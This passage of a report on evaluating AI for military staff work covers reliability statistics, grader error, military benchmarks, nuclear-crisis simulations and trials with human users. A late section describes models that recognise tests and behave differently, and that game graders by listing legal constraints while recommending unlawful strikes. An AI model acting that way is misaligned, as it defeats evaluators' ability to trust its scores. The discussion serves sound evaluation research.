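The Princeton team's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has the corrected results. Accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87, and consistency of outcome from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on consistency because it failed so regularly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

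The researchers conclude that rapid gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. The scale somewhat exaggerates this contrast. Overall reliability averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and every agent already scored at least 0.84 on robustness, which left little room to improve. The best agent also fell only 0.13 short of a perfect reliability score, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31. Still, the separate measures show weaknesses that matter to a military user. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but several did markedly worse when the same request was worded differently, as it will be when it comes from different staff officers. Recent models estimated their overall success rate better than older ones did, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

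Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, that agents would become perfectly reliable in three years if the present trend continued in a straight line. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They may be wrong about the difficulty, but each of these levels takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate as the one before.

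### Errors that come in groups

Errors on new items can also be correlated. Names from the same day's reports share the same radio operators, weather and confusing battle, so their errors tend to occur together. Suppose the brigade tests 1,000 names, 100 from each of ten days, and the correlation within a day is 0.05. The formula for repeated runs also applies here, and it makes the 1,000 names equivalent to about 168 independent ones. A test with no errors would then bound the failure rate at 1.8 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. If the brigade instead takes 20 names from each of 50 days, the test is equivalent to one with 513 independent names.

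Errors with a common cause are most dangerous when many units use one model. For example, 1,000 units might each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, about one unit is wrong each day, and its neighbours may notice. If the errors have a common cause, such as a new enemy formation whose name the model always misreads, nothing may go wrong for years and then all 1,000 units are wrong on the same day. The average error rate is the same in both cases. A day without errors across the whole force is therefore only one test of whatever the units have in common, and an enemy who discovers the cause can choose when they fail. Buying a second model may not solve this. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) reports a commercial test of 18 leading models, which tended to fail on the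 same tasks.

### When the grader is wrong

All these calculations assume that the scores are correct. Automatic scoring by exact match, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches the answer key, can be very inaccurate. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones, so a system that was right 82 per cent of the time would have scored 48 per cent. The answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

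Many testers now use a language model as the grader. Averaging repeated scores reduces the grader's random variation, but not any consistent bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for bias by having people score a sample of the same answers, which shows how often the grader accepts good answers and rejects bad ones. Suppose it accepts 95 per cent of good answers and rejects 90 per cent of bad ones. A system that is 99 per cent reliable will then score about 94 per cent, and testers can work back from that score to 99. But if the grader actually accepts 96 per cent of good answers, the same score means the system is only 97.8 per cent reliable, and its failure rate is more than twice what the testers thought. Testers therefore need a precise measure of the grader's error rates to verify a very reliable system.

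Human experts also make mistakes and disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that agreement among three examiners marking the same Thai bar-exam essays was 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. All three marked only 15 answers in common, so the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. Model graders agreed with one another much more, but graders can agree and all be wrong. One compromise is for a model to score the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a person. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that asking the grader how confident it was worked best for identifying the uncertain cases. Most of the confidence ratings were high, however, so testers have to set the threshold based on the range of ratings the grader actually gives.

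The brigade's list is fairly easy to grade, because a report either names a unit or does not. Two analysts can mark the reports separately, and a third can settle their differences. A summary of enemy intentions has no comparable answer key, and disagreements among graders would limit the precision of any reliability figure.

### Designing the test

Testers learn more from trials when they choose the conditions deliberately. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), published in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, applies the methods of designed experiments to language models. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, recommends that testers first diagram the whole system and list the factors that might affect its performance. These include the user's experience and workload, the wording of the request, the difficulty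 of the task, and the format and age of the documents. Each factor gets two or more levels, such as a clean digital file and a poor scan. The list soon grows too long to test in full, so testers have to choose the factors that matter most for the mission.

They then vary the chosen factors together. For the brigade, five might be enough: typed reports or radio transcripts, 60 reports or 150, familiar or unfamiliar unit names, consistent or contradictory reports, and experienced or new analysts. If the brigade runs one simulated day of each of the 32 combinations, it gets 16 days at each setting of every factor. Changing one factor at a time, with 16 days for each of the six conditions, would take 96 days and wouldn't show whether unfamiliar names cause trouble only in radio transcripts.

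O'Brien adds prompts that exploit known weaknesses. Training models partly on human approval can make them too ready to agree with the user, so some questions should contain a false claim that the system must contradict. Others should have "no" as the right answer, or ask for something the documents do not contain. Testers can also reply "Are you sure?" to a correct answer and see whether the system abandons it. For simple recall she accepts a model as grader, but for summaries and reasoning she prefers a jury of subject experts. She warns that testers can treat pass-or-fail trials as equivalent only if earlier questions do not influence later ones, so they should make sure no earlier exchange remains in the model's working text.

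How much a buyer can test also depends on its access to the model. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) describes three cases. An agency that builds its own model can inspect everything and test throughout. One that adapts an existing model can test at each retraining, which is every six months in the paper's example. One that buys a finished product, such as a drone that obeys text messages, sees only inputs and outputs and tests once before purchase. The brigade, like the drone buyer, cannot see inside the model, but it has to test again with each new version.

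Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend running the same document through the system repeatedly to check that it extracts the same facts each time, and adding misspellings and unusual jargon to see whether it still works. They also warn that the field has no standard way to tell whether a test was thorough enough. Confidence bounds do not solve this problem, because they apply only to the kinds of cases the testers included.

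The brigade could run each of the 32 combinations three times, using different archived reports each time, and check 40 names from each of the 96 simulated days. That gives 3,840 names, equivalent to about 1,300 independent names if the correlation within a day is 0.05. If the final lists omit no more than about six of the 3,840, the brigade can be confident that the system meets its limit of five missed units per 1,000, provided that it weights the results by how often each condition occurs in real life. Each of the two checking analysts would spend 48 hours on the test, at 30 minutes per simulated day. Preparing the answer key takes longer, but O'Brien notes that testers can reuse a good design when the system changes.

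### Errors too rare to test for

The errors that matter most are too rare for any of this testing to find. One industrial safety standard that Rabanser and colleagues cite requires a dangerous-failure probability below one in 100,000. Showing that directly would take about 300,000 trials without a dangerous failure, or 25 years of one expert's working time at ten minutes per trial. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours without such an error to show. Aviation can rely partly on software that behaves the same way every time and on engineers' analysis of how each part might fail, but language models do not yet allow either to the same degree.

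Even a weak bound is useful because it shows how much harm the test has not ruled out. For example, confusing friendly and enemy units up to twice a week may be tolerable in a summary that two analysts check, but not in a list that goes straight to the artillery.

Stress tests can tighten the bound by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose 2 per cent of the brigade's entries involve a friendly unit whose name resembles an enemy one. If the system handles 299 such entries without a mistake, its failure rate on them is probably below 1 per cent, which would add at most one error per 5,000 entries overall. Reaching the same bound with ordinary entries would take about 15,000 error-free entries. But stress tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

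Checks outside the model can stop errors whose cause nobody foresaw. A simple program can block any entry that marks a unit on the brigade's list of friendly units as hostile. A reviewer who catches nine errors out of ten reduces the error rate tenfold, as long as the cases the model gets wrong are not also the ones the reviewer tends to get wrong. Testers can plant a few hundred errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers find, rather than wait for rare errors to occur naturally.

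Some tasks, like the 90-second missile defence that Emil Michael described, leave no time for a human check, so testers would have to rely heavily on simulation. A simulator can run a million engagements and score them automatically, without expert hours. But the resulting bound applies only to the decoys that the programmers imagined, and the enemy may use different ones.

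## What military benchmarks measure and what they have found

Testers can run a benchmark on a new model quickly because the items and the scoring rule stay the same. Several benchmarks now cover military subjects, including the law of war, operational planning and nuclear crises. The best come close to real staff work, but judging from a score whether a model is fit for a mission takes four steps, and no published benchmark supports all four.

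Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of questions on the law of war correctly, and a headquarters wants it to check strike plans for legal problems. The score is good evidence for that use only if all of these are true:

1. The items represent the task. The questions cover the legal problems that come up in real strike plans.
2. The scoring reflects what matters. Overlooking a hospital costs more than misquoting a regulation.
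3. The test setting resembles use. The model gets the same kinds of documents, instructions and time limits as in the headquarters.
4. The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### From manuals to staff work

The easiest way to write military questions is to take them from manuals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its Joint Ethics Regulation and a Marine Corps training text on rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned clauses from these texts into questions. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and checked by hand that the source supported each answer.

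One question describes a target whose destruction will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct option states the rule of proportionality and requires the unit to take feasible precautions. The wrong options are that any civilian deaths rule out the attack, and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection at all. Both are extreme enough that a reader who knows no law could guess the answer. A lawyer reviewing a strike plan already knows the rule and has to decide whether 15 deaths are excessive for this target. The question does not test that judgment. Another question is about how an ethics official should respond to an enquiry about a general's financial disclosure form, which involves a real regulation but has no bearing on strikes.

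*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of knowledge. The team, from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, took passages from public American doctrine and ten years of defence news. Language models wrote questions about the passages, such as what a unit is for or why a deployment took place. GPT-5 then discarded the questions it rated unclear, unsupported or too easy, which left 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice ones.

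The team also trained a small model on defence material. It got 86 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, against 77 per cent for a general model of the same size and 78 per cent for a larger one. Specialised training evidently helped, but part of the gain may come from familiarity with the style of question. The training material included about 255,000 questions and answers that the team had produced from other passages by the same process as the test questions.

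*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on mission analysis, an early stage of planning in which a staff reads its orders and intelligence and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Real planning documents are too sensitive to use, so experts invented ten crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of which contradict one another. The model writes a brief of up to 3,000 words. A grader checks it against a list of findings that a competent staff would make and mistakes it would avoid, 1,257 items in all.

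Across the models in the main comparison, briefs included 58 per cent of the findings that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 per cent of those that the model had to infer. Every model showed this pattern. Tests of knowledge therefore tend to cover the part of a planner's job that models do best, and a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can do the rest of the job.

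*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 136 historical engagements since 1945 into anonymous scenarios and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. In about half of the scenarios, one side is more than three times as strong as the other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 out of 1 for tactical quality when the two sides were nearly equal and 0.76 when they were badly mismatched. An average over all 136 scenarios would therefore overstate how well the model performs for a force fighting insurgents.

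### What counts as a correct answer

The four benchmarks define success so differently that nobody should compare their scores directly.

| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Grader | Newest models tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR 2025, Johns and colleagues | The option that matches a clause in a manual | Answer key | GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 95.4% |
| SALUTE, Park and colleagues | An answer that matches a passage of doctrine or news | Answer key, or a model for open questions | GPT-5 | 92.2% on multiple choice |
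| WARBENCH, Li and colleagues | A plan that meets a tactical marking scheme and, separately, a legal checklist | Three models | GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 out of 1 for tactics, 92.0% for legal compliance |
| MA-Bench, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | A brief that makes the expected findings and avoids listed mistakes | One model | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 | 62% of items |

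The benchmarks also differ in how heavily they weight serious errors. ARMOR's overall score is a plain average of 12 categories, so rules on reporting count as much as rules on civilians. WARBENCH's tactical score has ten points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own troops, and none for obeying the law. A plan that involves a war crime could therefore earn full tactical marks, so a reader needs the legal score as well. MA-Bench's weights come closest to a commander's priorities. It awards nine points for a critical finding and two for a useful detail, and deducts nine for a critical mistake.

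Legal compliance in WARBENCH ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. The models that identified fewer legal constraints also broke more of them, so Li and colleagues concluded that most violations came from failing to identify a rule rather than from disregarding one the model had identified. Longer reasoning may be a simple remedy. When five of the models reasoned at length before answering, their compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average.

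In MA-Bench, the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. About 60 per cent of the missed findings were plain omissions, and very few were errors. In one crisis, for example, a table named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5's brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". Someone reading only the brief would not notice the omission. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest listed mistakes, about three per brief, but came fifth for coverage. A headquarters more worried about false statements than gaps might reasonably prefer it to Muse Spark 1.3.

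The 62 per cent figure is hard to judge because the study does not show whether people would leave out less. Experienced planners graded some of the models' briefs but did not write any themselves, because a brief takes a human team a week or more. A human staff might also miss many of the listed findings, especially within 3,000 words. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the length limit, GPT-6 Astra's weighted score rose by 0.08, so the limit accounts for part of the shortfall.

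Using models to write and grade the tests can also make the scores less reliable. The three models that graded WARBENCH were also among the nine tested. On a sample of 27 scenarios, Li and colleagues found that model graders agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time when they used a checklist written by military lawyers, and 71 per cent without it. Even with the checklist, the 11 per cent disagreement rate is too high to settle whether Claude Opus 4.6, at 92.0 per cent, complies with the law more often than GPT-5.4 Pro, at 88.5. In SALUTE, GPT-5 both filtered the questions and got the top score. Removing questions whose official answer GPT-5 disagreed with would tend to raise its score.

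MA-Bench did more to check its grader, GPT-5.6. A second grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the models in nearly the same order. Four planners also graded a sample. They agreed with one another only moderately (0.42 out of 1), and GPT-5.6 agreed with them about as well. Agreement was much lower on whether a brief contained a serious mistake, so the counts of mistakes are less certain than the counts of omissions.

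### Missing reports, small computers and refusals

Headquarters rarely have complete information, so Li and colleagues deleted part of each scenario and ran it again. Claude Opus 4.6's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with 20 per cent of the sentences missing, to 0.74 with 40 per cent missing and to 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Contradictory reports did more damage, and the score dropped to 0.48 when the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the tactical facts. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other, which an enemy could exploit.

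Some of this decline is unavoidable. The marking scheme gives points for identifying every priority target, and no planner can identify a target that the documents no longer mention. It gives no points for asking for more information, which may be the best thing to do when 60 per cent of the scenario is missing. Without results from human planners on the same damaged scenarios, nobody can tell how much of the decline is due to the models.

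Troops who lose their connection to a data centre may need a model that fits on a laptop. Developers can shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely, for example with four bits each instead of 16. When Li and colleagues compressed three small models this way, Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance fell from 31 per cent to 7.5 per cent. The compressed models still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to produce a decision on a gaming laptop, against a target of five seconds. Testers should therefore test the compressed copy that troops will carry. All three models were unfit for the task even before compression, so the experiment does not show how much compression would harm a strong model.

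Refusals also depend on the setting. In WARBENCH, the three commercial models each refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. Frequent refusals are not a sign of legal judgment either, since GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 per cent, yet Claude complied with the law more often. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, with no message to the user. Excluding those nine, the model scored about the same as Claude Opus 5.

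ARMOR recorded far fewer refusals, at most 1.7 per cent for any model. But Johns and colleagues had reviewed the questions to avoid violent content, and real requests from a targeting cell would contain a lot of it. Some of the refused questions were about weapons control, where words such as "engage" seem to have triggered the models' filters. A military customer may receive a version with different filters, and therefore a different refusal rate, from the public product.

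The age of the models matters too. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which tied for first on ARMOR, were already old when the results were presented in May 2026. ARMOR reports testing 21 models but lists scores for 20, many of them small. SALUTE appeared in September 2026 and covers mostly small models, with GPT-5 for comparison. WARBENCH's results date from early 2026, and only MA-Bench includes GPT-6 Astra. All four benchmarks test models alone, not complete military systems with people checking the output.

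### What models choose in simulated crises

Some researchers study questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a state should escalate a crisis. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Those results started the debate, but the models tested are now several generations old.

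Wargames are slow to repeat for each new model release. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, therefore wrote short scenarios that models can answer by choosing from two or three options. Their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* contains 400 of these scenarios. They tested seven models from 2024 and found large differences in how readily the models recommended force. Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model were the most aggressive, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained.

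How warlike a model seemed depended greatly on the options it was given. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to choose between using force and not using it, it recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. When the researchers added the option of threatening force, it usually chose that instead.

CSIS and Scale AI followed this with a study of nuclear policy. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose a strike in under 2 per cent of its answers.

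The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this for 42 per cent of prompts, so its high rate of nuclear choices partly reflects instability. But a consistent model is not necessarily cautious, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight and also chose nuclear strikes most often.

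Answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, models made nuclear choices 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike raised the rate for some models, but by no more than about 8 percentage points. The differences between countries may reflect real states' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. A quarter of the explanations the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. In the 2025 benchmark, models were more likely to recommend force to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. A tendency that appears in one kind of decision may therefore not appear in another.

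Deadlines can have an even larger effect. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from about 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but seldom in the others. None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

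These results come from a small number of games. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. He describes the models as having distinct personalities and calls Gemini "The Madman", but some of the erratic play may have come from the instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Even so, a model that seems restrained in a test with no time limit may behave very differently in a crisis with a deadline.

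Payne's models played heads of state who wanted to win, whereas a staff officer preparing advice for a commander would usually ask a model for several options and the risks of each. Jensen and colleagues gave models a fixed list of options, which they argue resembles the way planners present choices to a decision-maker. They also reran some prompts with "None of the above" added to the list. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. At least one of two reviewers could match 70 per cent of these alternatives to the model's usual choice. The multiple-choice format therefore seems to preserve the general direction of a model's advice but lose the conditions, which a commander may need most.

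The simulations cannot show that a model's advice is too aggressive, because nobody has agreed on the right amount of aggression and neither 2026 study collected human answers for comparison. They are better evidence of how consistent the advice is. Two officers who ask the same model the same question may get opposite recommendations without knowing it. Before using a model to compare courses of action, a headquarters should run its own typical questions many times, with different wordings, deadlines and countries, and look at the spread of answers as well as the most common one.

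### The case for a shared repository

Few researchers build military benchmarks. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counts 8,208 benchmark studies of language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, and finds that only about 2 per cent concern defence. The count is rough because it comes from a simple search of one website for research papers, and it would miss classified work. Most of the defence studies the search found deal with cyberattacks and biological threats, and very few cover logistics, intelligence or planning.

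CSIS proposes a shared repository of benchmarks for specific military tasks, with contributions from universities, companies, nonprofits and the armed forces. The Pentagon has guidelines for testing AI but no such repository. Contributors would agree on common methods and test models in realistic conditions, including wargames and degraded communications. They would also run uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without AI. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, who wrote the proposal, helped to write both of the CSIS crisis benchmarks, so they have a stake in the idea. It is still a good idea, because a brigade could never write 1,257 expert items by itself, and shared tests would let it compare vendors without relying on their marketing.

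The main risk is that published items end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a model can do 80 per cent of a task but has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of the items. It will score 86 per cent, and the extra six points won't reflect any ability it can use in the field. A planning model should know the doctrine behind an item, but memorising the item doesn't show that it does. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues kept their items off the internet before testing and then released everything, so that others could check the work and test new models. The October 2026 scores are therefore more trustworthy than any that later models will get on the same items. Jensen and colleagues withheld most of their 2025 scenarios so that they could reuse them.

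A repository could share methods, sample items and grading tools while keeping the live questions secret or replacing them regularly. Outsiders could no longer check every answer key, but the scores would stay meaningful for longer.

Benchmarks also lose their value when most models do well on them. On ARMOR, the top nine models are within 1.5 percentage points of one another. With 519 questions, the margin of error on a score of 95 per cent is about two points either way, so the order of those nine is mostly due to chance. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored almost 90 per cent. Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers could require models to pass the benchmark before they enter secure networks. It might catch a very weak model, but it cannot show which of two good models is safer, or whether a new release is slightly worse than the last.

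MA-Bench leaves far more room for improvement, but its ten crisis scenarios are too few to separate models with similar scores. The top three models have weighted scores of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.51, and the gaps between them are smaller than the margins of error, which are about 0.08 either way. Adding new scenarios would help more than adding requirements to the existing ten, just as adding names from more days helped more in the brigade's test.

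### When a model recognises the test

Some language models can detect that they are being tested, and some try to find out how they will be scored. This undermines the last of the four steps, that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Larger tests do not solve the problem, because even three thousand trials without a failure show only that a system is reliable under test, and it may behave differently in use.

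Many military benchmarks are easy to recognise as tests because they use country names like "Nation A", lettered options and fixed answer formats. A model that recognises a test might follow the law of war more carefully than it would in a real headquarters. In a crisis simulation, it might instead act more recklessly than it would in a real crisis, treating the scenario as a game and using nuclear weapons as freely as a human player would. Testers cannot tell from the scores alone whether either has happened.

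A model that has learned how it is scored can also raise its marks without doing better work. For example, if a grader gives credit for naming legal constraints, the model can name them all and then recommend an unlawful strike. Li and colleagues guard against this by scoring separately whether a model mentions a constraint and whether its plan obeys it. MA-Bench's word limit and penalties for mistakes make it harder to gain marks by listing every conceivable finding.

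Testers can also make the test look more like ordinary work. If the brigade enters archived field reports through its usual interface, with its usual instructions, the model gets fewer clues that it is being tested than it would from a numbered list of questions. Some clues will remain, such as old dates or a battle the model has already read about.

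## Testing the model together with the people who use it

Benchmarks score a model's output, but a commander usually receives that output after other people have checked and changed it. Those people may correct the model's mistakes, pass them on or add their own. For most military uses, testers therefore have to assess the model and its users together.

Testing a model and its users separately does not show how well they will work together. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone. When the AI was better than the people, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. The AI in those experiments was much weaker than today's, but people still have to know when to overrule it.

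### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, people do the same task with and without the model. CSIS likens these studies to randomised trials in medicine and wants the measures, such as errors avoided or decision time saved, to suit each task. Testers should assign the model at random, because if staff choose for themselves, the keenest and most skilled may try it first and make it look better than it is.

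Asking users what they think of a model is quicker. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated an assistant's answers to five tactical questions. The average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5, depending on which of three models the assistant used. Ratings like these suggest that pilots would be willing to use the assistant, but not that they would make better decisions with it.

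Users can even be wrong about whether a tool helps. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Programming tools have improved greatly since then, but users' impressions still can't replace measurement.

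To run an uplift study of its daily summary, the brigade could borrow 32 analysts from several headquarters and put them in pairs (the numbers are again invented). Testers prepare 64 archived days of reports, each with an answer key. Two pairs work on each day, and a random draw decides which pair checks the system's draft and which compiles the list by hand. Each pair does eight days, four with the draft and four by hand, in random order, and never sees the same day twice. A difficult day or a weak pair then affects both sides of the comparison equally.

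The testers measure three things:

- **Time:** how long the analysts work before they sign off the list.
- **Error:** the penalty points in the final list, scored by graders who do not know how the analysts made it.
- **Missed error:** the share of mistakes in the system's draft that are still there after the check. Testers plant some extra mistakes, and also count correct entries that the analysts wrongly changed.

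Suppose a handmade list incurs 15 points a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. By the usual formula, the brigade has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of five points if it collects 64 days of data on each side of the comparison.

When the vendor offers a new version, the brigade can repeat the study with the old version's drafts instead of the handmade lists. It should also repeat the study after a month or two of daily use, because analysts who have come to trust the system may check it less carefully.

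### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has published results from three trials held in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and tested them in simulated combat. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* explains that each trial covered a different step in the battle managers' work.

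| Trial | Step | Comparison | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Deciding what could be done about an object on the battlefield | Crews without tools, then with them | Seven times faster with tools | Software errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July | Matching weapons to targets | Crews with and without tools | 10 plans in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Software errors on par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
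| DASH 3, autumn | Drafting courses of action | Software against people | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

DASH 1 was close to an uplift study. Crews worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Since the run without tools came first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools by having half the crews start with the tools.

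Officials gave very different figures for the software's speed in DASH 2. By Major General Robert Claude's timings, shown in the table, the software finished its batch of plans 120 times faster than the staff and produced 400 times as many plans per minute. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the 400-fold figure. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, spoke of recommendations "sixteen-fold faster" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The two officials may have timed different steps. A commander would want to know how long a crew took to settle on a plan that worked.

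Some of the software's plans would have failed. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave an example in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Someone who didn't check the weather could think such a plan was reasonable. Ohlund estimated that one fix would have raised the validity of one vendor's recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90.

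Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the most impressive result, from DASH 3, citing Ohlund. The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, against people's typical performance, at 48 per cent. The task also put the people at a disadvantage. *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training and replaced the data they knew with unclassified stand-ins. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company with the best tool had reformatted it all for its software. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that troops can carry out.

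The Air Force's accounts of DASH 3 do not explain what made a plan "viable", who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. They also omit the number of plans, so 97 per cent could mean 29 out of 30 or 2,910 out of 3,000. The software had made mistakes about weather in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather. The organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making such mistakes.

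The figures also don't measure how well the crews and the software planned together. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good foundation. The most useful result would have been the share of plans that were viable after crews had improved them. Henley reports that participants' trust in the tools rose during the trial, which is good only if they still noticed the bad plans.

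Quality seems to have improved greatly between the second and third trials, but the task, the scenarios and the type of comparison all changed, so the figures do not form a trend. The Air Force has also not named the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tools used language models, or which ones, and cannot apply the results to a particular version.

Later trials have tested longer stretches of the work. In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three steps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now finish five or six in that time. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way. Another DASH trial compared crews' baseline runs with runs using the vendors' tools, but the official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with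 AI, Space Force integration*, contains no performance figures.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Kane and Chaudhry expect language models to encourage this bias because the models write fluently and can supply precise coordinates and ranked targets. People can also trust a machine too little. The War Zone describes an older test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

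In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a national-security setting with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so we cannot tell from the experiment how often officers in a headquarters defer to a machine. But if soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make them more deferential.

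Two remedies have experimental support. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors in a simulated flight task when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by having them decide for themselves first. These interfaces reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation with the advice did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a headquarters that chose its interface by user satisfaction might choose the wrong one.

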